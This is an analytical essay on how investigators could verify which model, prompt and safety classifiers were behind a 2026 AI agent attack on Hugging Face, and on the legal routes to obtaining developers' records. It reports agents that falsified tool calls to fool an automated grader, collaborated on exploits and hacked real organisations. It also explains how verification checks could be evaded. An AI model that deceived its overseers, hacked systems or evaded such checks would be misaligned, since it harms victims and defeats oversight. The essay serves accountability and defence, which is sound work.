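Such a record makes a test after an incident more useful. If a tracker shows no change between 1 July and 1 August, a detailed test on 1 August is fair evidence about the model that the endpoint served in between. It is much weaker evidence about classifiers, because the letter "x" that the tracker sends is unlikely to trigger one. The classifiers could be off for a week without changing the tracker's results. Detecting that would also require regular refusal probes, and even those wouldn't reveal an exemption that applied only to another customer's account.

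### Text and code left by an agent

An affected platform usually can't test the agent that attacked it. It has only what the agent left behind, such as scripts, commands, file names and perhaps a few messages. Hugging Face couldn't identify the model from a log of 17,000 events, and the research suggests that better software might not have helped.

Writing style can identify a model when the responses are long and the model is known to be one of a few candidates. Bruckner cites a study in which a classifier matched full chat responses to the correct one of five models 97% of the time. But such a classifier always picks a model from its list. In July, the main model was unknown outside OpenAI, so the classifier would have picked some other model, possibly with high confidence.

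Commands are also less distinctive than prose, because many have a standard form that leaves a model little choice. The agents in July also shared their work. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit that another agent had developed, so a script from a Sol agent might be in the research model's style. If an investigator pooled the files from all 700 agents, the research model's output would dominate and Sol might go undetected. The mixture test by Miao and colleagues can't solve this, because it needs hundreds of answers to known questions.

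Several recent studies try to identify agents by their actions instead of their prose. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) uses the clicks and other actions of web-browsing agents as evidence of which model is behind them. All the agents in the study used the same harness, and the paper acknowledges that a trace reflects the model and harness together. But an attacker's harness is normally unknown. The same model might look like a different model in an unfamiliar harness, or two models in one harness might look alike.

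Models also seem to have stable working habits. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses records of agents doing real tasks and finds six traits that vary between models, such as how much they plan and how talkative they are. Four of the six concern language, so they are hard to measure from a victim's logs, which contain few of the agent's own words. How models compare on these traits also changes from one generation to the next, so an investigator would need recent examples.

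*AgentTrace* (2026) uses evidence closer to what a victim can see, namely the arguments an agent passes to its tools and the errors that come back, without access to the agent's reasoning. But it also assumes a known list of candidate models, and the auditor chooses the tasks. A victim doesn't choose the attacker's task, although one that noticed an intrusion early could set up a decoy system and watch how the agent handled errors there.

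For now, style and behaviour are more useful for suggesting where to look than for identifying who was responsible. If the leftover code resembled the output of one developer's models, investigators would have good reason to ask that developer to search its records but little reason to accuse it publicly, especially since an attacker could have another model rewrite the code.

A victim can make that search much more reliable by planting distinctive signals, called canaries, in material that the agent will read. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this method. The agent's harness sends the material to the model, so the canary enters the model company's logs. The company then searches its logs from a narrow window of time for the canary and finds the account and session. In tests, this worked for agents that handled messages, browsed the web or carried out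 cyber tasks, even when the canary changed form along the way.

A canary leads to the session whose records may contain the checkpoint and refusal settings, though it doesn't identify them by itself. Hugging Face could have put a different random string in each file listing and asked the large AI companies to search for those strings. That would have worked only if OpenAI had searched its internal research runs as well as its customers' accounts. The method would fail against an open model running on the attacker's own machines.

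## Recomputing recorded outputs on the claimed model

An investigator who has an agent's transcript can test a claim about which model wrote it by loading the claimed checkpoint, giving it the recorded context and checking whether it would have produced the recorded tokens. Recomputation can test text from months ago if somebody kept the weights, whereas black-box tests show how an endpoint behaves today.

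Checking a recorded output takes less computing than generating it. A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Once the text exists, the model can process it all at once and compute what it would have predicted at every position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual speedup at three to five times.

### Checking one token

Suppose a transcript contains a command that begins with "wget", a tool for downloading files. The investigator runs the claimed model on everything before that word and gets a probability for each possible next token. The serving software picks a token at random using these probabilities, so it doesn't always pick the most likely one. It generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers.

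Most modern serving software uses Gumbel-Max sampling. It adds a random number to each token's logit (the model's raw score, here the logarithm of the token's probability) and picks the token with the highest total. The figures below are invented and assume a temperature of 1.

| Token | Probability | Logit | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 60% | −0.51 | 0.10 | −0.41 |
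| wget | 30% | −1.20 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| python | 10% | −2.30 | 0.90 | −1.40 |

The replay predicts "wget", which matches the transcript. If the transcript had "curl" there, that would be a mismatch with a gap of 0.61 between the two totals, even though "curl" was the more likely word.

Without the seed, the investigator would know only that the model chooses "wget" 30% of the time. One token is weak evidence, but thousands of tokens can still show which of two checkpoints fits the text better. To detect some errors, Karvonen and colleagues needed five to ten times as much text without the seed. They also showed that a provider could fool the seedless test by adjusting the temperature. A seed is only a few bytes, so providers have little reason not to store it.

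### Why an exact replay fails

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that keeps three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A GPU's order of addition depends partly on how many requests it is processing together, so the same prompt can give slightly different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet. Different GPUs and software versions also add in different orders. *Vosti* (2026) lists further causes, such as splitting a long prompt into pieces or reusing stored results from an earlier request.

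These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks. *MarginGate* (2026) found that such changes are rare and occur when the top two tokens have almost equal scores. A single changed token can alter the rest of the answer. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of one model on the same prompt gave 80 different answers, although the software always took the most likely token.

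An investigator should feed the recorded text into the model rather than let it generate its own continuation. The model then predicts each token from the recorded text before it, so one mismatch doesn't affect later predictions.

Fixing the hardware and the order of the calculations can make replay exact. In *EigenAI* (2026), the logits and tokens from 10,000 runs on NVIDIA H100 GPUs matched bit for bit, though an older type of GPU gave slightly different logits. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted deterministic methods. But an investigator can't apply these methods to a run that has already happened, so for most past incidents they will need a test that tolerates small numerical differences.

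### TOPLOC

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes, instead of tokens. The provider has to save a short fingerprint of them during the run:

1. After every 32 new tokens, the provider's software takes the activations from the model's last hidden layer and finds the 128 largest. Rounding errors affect large values least.
2. It computes a polynomial that passes through the positions and values of those 128 numbers, and stores the coefficients.
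3. Later, the verifier runs the claimed model over the whole text and finds the 128 largest activations at the same point.
4. The verifier compares them with the values from the polynomial. Each number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits.
5. The check fails if more than 38 exponents differ. It also fails if the mantissas differ by more than 10 on average, or by a median of more than 8, among the numbers whose exponents match.

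The 128 coefficients take 256 bytes, and a number needed to decode them takes two more. TOPLOC's fingerprints therefore take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8.1 GB per billion tokens. Storing the full final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models in the tests, would take about 8.2 TB for the same billion tokens. If the roughly 1,300 July transcripts averaged five million tokens each, their fingerprints would take about 52 GB.

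Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28 mismatched exponents out of 128. Runs with an altered system prompt had at least 67, even when the only addition was a short instruction to praise tacos, and runs with a different model had at least 125. The margins are wide, but the researchers chose the thresholds after examining error statistics from the same experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of how well the method would work on other models and hardware. They expect small prompt changes and light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

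Saving the fingerprints added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking them took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model with the help of strangers' computers. Checking the text was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The project could reduce the work further by checking only a random sample, since the computers' owners didn't know which answers it would check.

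More seriously for an incident investigation, TOPLOC's fingerprint shows that a text and a set of activations match, but not that the model wrote the text. If a helpful-only model carried out an attack, a developer that wanted to blame the ordinary version could run that version over the finished transcript, save the fingerprints, and pass the check. Registering the fingerprints in an outside log during the run would make this harder.

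### DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, uses the seed to deal with that weakness. The verifier recomputes the totals for each token, as in the example above, and calculates

d = total of the predicted token − total of the recorded token

If the tokens match, d is zero. If they differ only because rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens, d is small. A wrong model or setting gives larger values more often. The verifier caps very large values, averages d over many tokens and compares the average with the results of honest runs. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. A developer could not easily pass off one model's text as another's, because the other model would usually have chosen different tokens with the same seed. But the seed has to be fixed before the run, or the developer could search for one that makes the tokens match.

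The method needs only the transcript, the seed and the weights, not fingerprints. The table shows how well it detected four changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models tested. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.9776 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
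| Compressed memory of earlier tokens | 0.8317 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

The low scores for temperature come from comparing the model with honest runs on several kinds of hardware. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even a change in temperature. Long transcripts like those from July should contain enough text, so the bigger problem would be small but consistent differences between the investigators' computers and the developer's, which don't average out however much text they check. Investigators should also replay some text that they know the claimed model wrote, on the same machine, to find out how much difference is normal.

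Karvonen and colleagues say generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens. At three dollars, replaying 6.5 billion tokens would cost about $20,000, though OpenAI's research model may cost more to run. By comparison, Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits during their six days of work on the transcripts, mostly for AI agents that read the transcripts.

The DiFR paper also describes a version that compares activations. This version detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC, but like TOPLOC it can't show that the model wrote the text.

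### Methods from 2026

*TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its own method detected 96% of a set of attacks, while TOPLOC detected 83%. Developers of a rival method have some freedom in choosing the attacks, but the result is another reason not to rely on TOPLOC's perfect score. The new method also keeps the inference private and lets the verifier work without a GPU, but it does not prove that the whole calculation was correct.

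Other designs require the provider to commit to its evidence before it learns what will be checked. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider commits to a record of the model's internal features, which slowed the service by about 3%. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider publish a hash of its model and commit to the logits behind every answer. An auditor then demands a proof for randomly chosen requests. The provider has to keep about 1 KB per token, more than 100 times as much as with TOPLOC, but the weights stay secret.

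All these methods need preparation before an incident. If somebody saved a transcript without fingerprints, commitments or seeds, an investigator can still compare how well different checkpoints predict the text.

### Settings that a replay can and cannot reveal

A replay can reveal any setting that changes which tokens the model writes, including the system prompt. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues replayed answers from five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Answers from Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged noticeably from the reference. Both companies used an older prompt format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The replay score alone could not have distinguished an old prompt from altered weights. To test whether the prompt is the cause, an investigator has to try other prompts and see which one makes the mismatches disappear.

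Replay might also establish whether OpenAI ran the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol in July or the "rail-free" version. If the two have different weights, an investigator could replay the Sol transcripts on each, and the version that produced them should match better. Neither the TOPLOC nor the DiFR experiments compared versions with and without refusal training, so it is uncertain how clear the result would be. Much of an agent's work consists of routine commands that both versions would write the same way, so the best passages to compare would be the agent's reasoning about whether to continue the attack.

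A classifier that only blocks text reads tokens the model has already chosen, so the text it allows is the same text the model would have written with the classifier off. Even a match on every token of a transcript therefore cannot show whether the classifier was on. Replay can detect a safeguard that changes the answer. For example, if a classifier sends a request to a weaker model, the match should fail where that model's text begins.

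The investigator can also rerun the classifier on the transcript. If the version from July flags hundreds of passages that reached the agent's tools without interruption, the classifier was probably off during the run. Alternatively, the account might have had an exemption, or the classifier might have had a higher threshold. This test requires the developer to have kept old versions of its classifiers with their thresholds, which are easy to overlook when everyone is focused on the main model. It also works only if the transcript contains something the classifier should have blocked.

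A replay also can't show what happened on the machines the agent used. When agents in July falsified their tool calls, the model wrote the recorded command and received the false result. Such a transcript would pass a replay because every token in it fits the context. For the same reason, a replay can't show whether the network was open.

A genuine transcript can fail the check if context is missing, because the model's output depended on text that the investigator doesn't have. The summaries that replace older text during a long run are the most likely to be missing. Container resets, which removed some recent activity from the July transcripts, may do less harm. According to Wijk and colleagues, a reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, so the missing text would no longer have been in the agent's context either.

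### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

TOPLOC and DiFR require the verifier to have the weights, which developers of closed models won't hand over. A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check an output without them. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash, and later produces a proof that those weights turn a given input into a given output. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the weights. If the proof system is sound, the developer has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof for a false claim.

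Producing the proof takes far longer than running the model. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one pass through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a model was trained, reports 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model in these papers is the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), Lim and Yong divided that model's calculation into 163 chunks and proved five of them.

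| System | Model size (parameters) | Proving time | Part of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | One full pass |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds | One full pass, after 986 seconds of preparation |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 131 seconds | The operations it covers, for 512 tokens |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds | Five of 163 chunks |

Ong and colleagues calculate that zkLLM would need weeks to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens. Their estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. It is probably too high for an investigation, because one pass over a finished text can cover many tokens. Even so, at 131 seconds per 512 tokens, proofs for 6.5 billion tokens would take more than 50 years on one machine. The actual time would be longer, since the agents' contexts were far longer than 512 tokens and their models were probably larger.

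Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only a random sample of chunks. The developer commits to the numbers that pass between chunks before learning which chunks it has to prove. The first and last chunks are always checked, along with three of the other 161 chosen at random, so a particular false chunk among those 161 has about a 2% chance of being checked. Raising that to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. Their prototype doesn't hide the weights, so it is not yet a zero-knowledge system.

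For an investigation, the bigger problem is that these systems usually prove the outputs of a simplified, whole-number version of the model. In Lim and Yong's tests, the simplified version and the original agreed on the most likely next token only about 85% of the time. An honest developer could therefore prove what the simplified version would write but be unable to prove a transcript that the original wrote. Lim and Yong also warn that such a proof isn't evidence that the original run took place.

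*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove the calculation that the serving software actually performed, including rounding. The proof also covers hidden system prompts and the reasoning budget, which would be very useful after an incident. So far, Song has produced such proofs only for small models, and one for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds. The default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the calculation, because the system is meant to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model. The first version does not cover safety classifiers, although a developer could commit to a classifier as a separate model.

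Like a hash, a proof also can't show whether the weights had refusal training.

### Keeping the weights as evidence

OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" its research model after the July incident, and they could not query it. Nothing they published suggests that OpenAI deleted the weights, so a replay may still be possible. If OpenAI lost the encryption keys, the evidence would be gone, as it would be if OpenAI had deleted the weights.

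OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to the model, since anyone who stole the weights could use them without classifiers. Each person with access and each machine that holds a decrypted copy increases the risk of theft. A developer worried about theft might reasonably want to delete such a model.

But without the weights, outsiders can't settle the open questions about the model, such as whether it was one checkpoint or several and how readily it refused harmful requests.

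Containing the model conflicts less with gathering evidence than it seems to, because replaying recorded outputs is much safer than running an agent. The model only has to compute scores for existing text, so it needs no tools or network access. Testing its refusals would require it to write answers, but still without tools. In both cases, the main danger is that someone might copy the weights while they are decrypted.

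*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes one way to reduce that danger. The provider records hashes and activations during a run, and the client later has selected parts of the model recomputed inside a trusted execution environment. A supervised replay of the July transcripts could work on similar lines:

1. OpenAI's staff move the encrypted weights to a machine with no network connection, together with the serving software from July, while an outside investigator watches.
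2. The machine decrypts the weights and hashes them. The investigator compares the result with any hash from before the incident and keeps a copy for later.
3. The investigator supplies transcripts without labels, including some that other models wrote.
4. The machine returns one score for each transcript and nothing else.
5. The staff erase the machine and return the weights to storage.

The unlabelled transcripts would help show that the test works. If the file matched the transcripts attributed to the research model and failed on the others, OpenAI could hardly have substituted an unrelated model. It could in theory have trained a substitute on the July transcripts, but the substitute would probably match those suspiciously well and do worse on transcripts that OpenAI had not expected. The investigator would also have to trust the machine, and hardware attestation could help with that.

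Storing the weights costs little. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB. The developer would also have to keep the software that splits text into tokens, the serving software, the random seeds and a record of which GPUs it used. If the developer decides that a model is too dangerous to keep even encrypted, it could invite investigators to run the replay first and delete the weights afterwards.

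## Investigators' access and legal powers to obtain records

Outsiders could replay the July transcripts only if OpenAI agreed or someone had the power to order it. The same is true of nearly all records that could establish a model's configuration. In the 2026 incidents, the public learned about these records either from the developers or from investigators the developers had invited.

### What OpenAI agreed to

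OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July, and the three investigators began work at its offices that evening. They had planned to stay for two days but ended up with six, spread over three visits. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agreement covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only being tested?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
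3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did different instances of the models collaborate significantly?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym, the hacking test, contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed publicly the day before.

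Only the first two questions concern the configuration, and they cover little more than the models and the prompts. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI had handled its own investigation, and how effective its safeguards were. The investigators did report that Sol's cyber classifiers were off, but their task did not include checking this against the records of the system that served the model.

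OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's account supports the end date. The start date is based only on OpenAI's statement, because checking for earlier administrator access was also out of scope.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for datasets, and OpenAI's staff extracted them. One dataset, a copy of the agents' message board, had about 20 million entries. The investigators worked directly with the 1.2 million that began with "zz", the agents' usual prefix for messages, and examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

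Investigators' access to records can depend on how much effort a developer is willing to make. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, but OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls on request so that the investigators could check their estimates, which means at least some of the exact times had survived. An investigator with legal powers might have been able to demand the times around a particular change of settings.

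OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could work, since their AI agents ran on its service. It raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them once would take nearly three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last.

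OpenAI let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work in general language, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They mention some redactions, including the details of the research model's training, and state that OpenAI made no others important to their conclusions.

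### The dispute over independence

Critics objected to calling this an independent investigation because OpenAI had set the dates, agreed the questions, kept the right to cut the text, and could decline to invite the same people next time. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI make the narrower point that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

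Wijk and colleagues acknowledge some of this pressure. They write that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI, apart from free use of its models for their analysis. METR depends on developers mainly for access, and it has other sources of money. METR's *Updates* lists an August announcement that the organisation had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

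The investigators defend the arrangement by pointing out that OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions and twice gave them more data. They call it an excellent precedent, and the way their access grew supports them to some extent. OpenAI invited them back after they questioned in their first draft how it had put the data together, and again after they noted in their second that the data was incomplete, so recording the gaps in writing seems to have been an effective way to get the missing data.

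The critics are right that this was much less independent than an air-accident investigation. But a right to redact only lets a company remove statements from a report. It doesn't let the company make the investigators assert something they believe is false. What the investigators reported, such as the agents' falsified tool calls, therefore deserves more trust than the absence of a problem from their report.

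METR kept its access to OpenAI after the August report. In October it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities. This suggests that OpenAI will tolerate some criticism, but it can't show whether a harsher report in August would have ended the relationship.

### The access METR had asked for

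On 28 July, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which The Decoder summarised in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted investigators to establish what had happened, including which safeguards were active, and then trace the behaviour to its causes in training. It said a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could first give the public the basic facts.

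The OpenAI investigation was of the narrower kind. The table compares it with the access METR wanted for a full one.

| Access | METR's proposal | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Sol, but not the research model |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
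| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training data | Search it with AI classifiers, for example for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Training experiments | Remove parts of the data and see how the model changes | Outside the agreed scope |

Running the model can reveal things that the transcript can't. In July, Anthropic said that Claude models had broken into real organisations because they appeared to believe they were in a simulation. For an alignment assessment of the incidents, released in September, Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and changed the evidence in front of it. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards the simulation theory,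 and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.

An investigator could test settings in the same way, by restarting OpenAI's research model just before it joined the attack, once with the original prompt and once with a production prompt. This would give much better evidence about the prompt's effect than a general statement about rates, and would take far less time than investigating the model's whole training history.

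The proposed search of training data could help show whether the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, which investigators can't learn from a hash of the weights. Many thousands of examples that rewarded the model for declining such requests would be direct evidence of this training. Investigators would still need to test the finished model, because later training can weaken what it learned earlier.

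### The investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff found a set of runs with internet access that their July search had missed. These runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

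METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one at OpenAI. METR has an initial eight weeks and can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic writes that it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but both must agree to any extension.

As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications had no report on these incidents. If METR started soon after Anthropic announced the agreement in September, the first eight weeks had ended by then. METR may have extended the investigation or may still be writing, and either would fit its estimate of weeks or months.

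In October, Anthropic also changed what METR can publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly challenge these without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were worried about their trade secrets.

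Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how the review terms changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They had read only the internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions, but if it had vetoed the review, the public might never have known it existed.

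METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November, after METR had seen extensive non-public data. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement was published, which is modest evidence that the new terms work, though it is only one case.

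Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is setting up three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is at the highest level, with similar publication rights and much more access. Readers of an outside evaluation therefore need to know which level the evaluator had, especially if the evaluation is favourable.

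Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Not seeing the architecture may matter little for questions about configuration, because an investigator can compare hashes of two checkpoints without knowing how the model works. Lack of access to customer data would be a serious obstacle if an attack came from a customer's account. Legal privilege could also limit what investigators see. OpenAI, for example, retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, and a company can often keep such advisers' reports confidential. Ordinary server logs don't become privileged just because a lawyer has read them, so investigators should ask for the logs as well as the reports.

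Investigators don't need an agreement to examine evidence that a developer has published. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its account of that run. Developers can't always publish full transcripts, which may contain stolen credentials or details of unrepaired flaws, but they can remove those details and say where they did so.

### Legal duties to keep and hand over records

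A regulator with legal powers can investigate without the developer's invitation. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Article 53 requires their developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must also track, document and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

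The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the model's source code. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

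These powers might not have covered the main model in the July attack, which was a research model. The Act covers models that developers place on the European market and exempts research, testing and development before they do so. Sol was a commercial product, so the Commission could ask for its documentation. OpenAI could argue that the research model was outside the Act because nobody outside the company used it. The Commission might reply that it needed information about the research model to assess Sol, particularly if the two shared training methods.

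The Act's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories undertake to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it, and to keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years. The Code calls for outside evaluators to have adequate access, including to versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, but much of what "adequate" means in practice has yet to be worked out.

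The Act will also require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months. These logs may be closer to what an investigator wants, but the rule does not apply yet and would not normally cover an internal hacking test.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Each report must include the date, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. That last item could help establish whether a model was in an internal test or in ordinary service, but the law doesn't require the report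 to list the prompts or classifiers.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and most of the definition involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The July attack would be more likely to qualify under another part, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents falsified their records, but mainly to fool the test's automated grader. OpenAI and a regulator could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the attack met the definition.

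If a developer redacts trade secrets or other sensitive details from the safety documents it must publish, the California law requires it to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. This requirement doesn't cover transcripts or weights. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours.

| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Records relevant to a configuration | Outside inspection |
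|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Documentation of training and testing; serious incidents | The Commission can demand information and test models |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | Incident documentation, kept for five years | Outside evaluators, with details left open |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Later | Automatic event logs, kept for six months | Authorities can request the logs |
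| California SB 53 | In force | Short incident reports; full text of redacted safety documents | No general right to inspect logs or weights |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | Depends on the state's enforcement powers |

None of these rules requires a developer to record which prompt, classifiers and network settings were in use during each internal run, so a developer could follow all of them and still be unable to answer the question Hugging Face faced in July.

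Arnold and Llerena argue that no American agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate an AI incident. They propose one modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage and their records, and the board can issue subpoenas, talk to employees and hire outside experts. Under their proposal, an AI investigation would open only after a clearly defined trigger and would be limited to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information.

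A duty to preserve evidence would probably be the most useful provision for verifying configurations. A rule based on how accident wreckage is treated could require a developer to hash the weights and save the serving settings before it locks a model away, as OpenAI did after the July attack. That would take hours at most, so it wouldn't delay containing a dangerous model for long.

Congress has so far used a weaker tool, letters from individual senators. According to midian182, in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions due 1 October, and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter with answers due 24 September. A company can ignore a senator's letter or answer it vaguely, but it has much less room to do so if a committee follows up with a subpoena.

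A page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a House bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. An auditor who already knew a company's systems could tell investigators which records existed and who kept them, though regular audits alone would not show what happened in a particular run.

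### What a victim or a host can demand

An affected platform can seek records without waiting for a regulator, and a contract is the quickest route if it has one. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so the two companies already had some agreement. A platform could add a clause to its terms requiring business customers to preserve logs and identify the model if their agents cause damage. The clause would be easy to write, although large customers might refuse it.

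Contracts are less useful for companies further removed from the AI developer. The cloud company Modal could use its terms of service to make demands of the customer whose container the agents had taken over, but that customer was itself a victim and had no records of OpenAI's model. A cloud host can usually suspend an account and save its own network logs without anyone's permission, so it should do both before pursuing a contract dispute.

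Developers have more leverage over their own contractors. Anthropic says it has set requirements for partners that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. If such requirements include keeping network settings and their change history, an investigator could find out who opened a connection, which is still unclear for the incidents at Irregular.

A victim without a contract can send a preservation letter asking a company to keep specified records because a lawsuit is likely. In the United States, a company has a duty to keep relevant records once it should expect a lawsuit, and the letter, though not a court order, makes it hard for the company to claim later that it did not expect one. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept. If the party destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the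 court can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party.

An investigator's letter to the company should name the records precisely. Staff who receive a general request for "all information about the incident" may not think to include the classifier thresholds or the random seeds. The letter should list the checkpoint files and their hashes, the system prompts, the serving settings, the classifier logs and the full transcripts, with the relevant dates. It should also ask the company to suspend automatic deletion.

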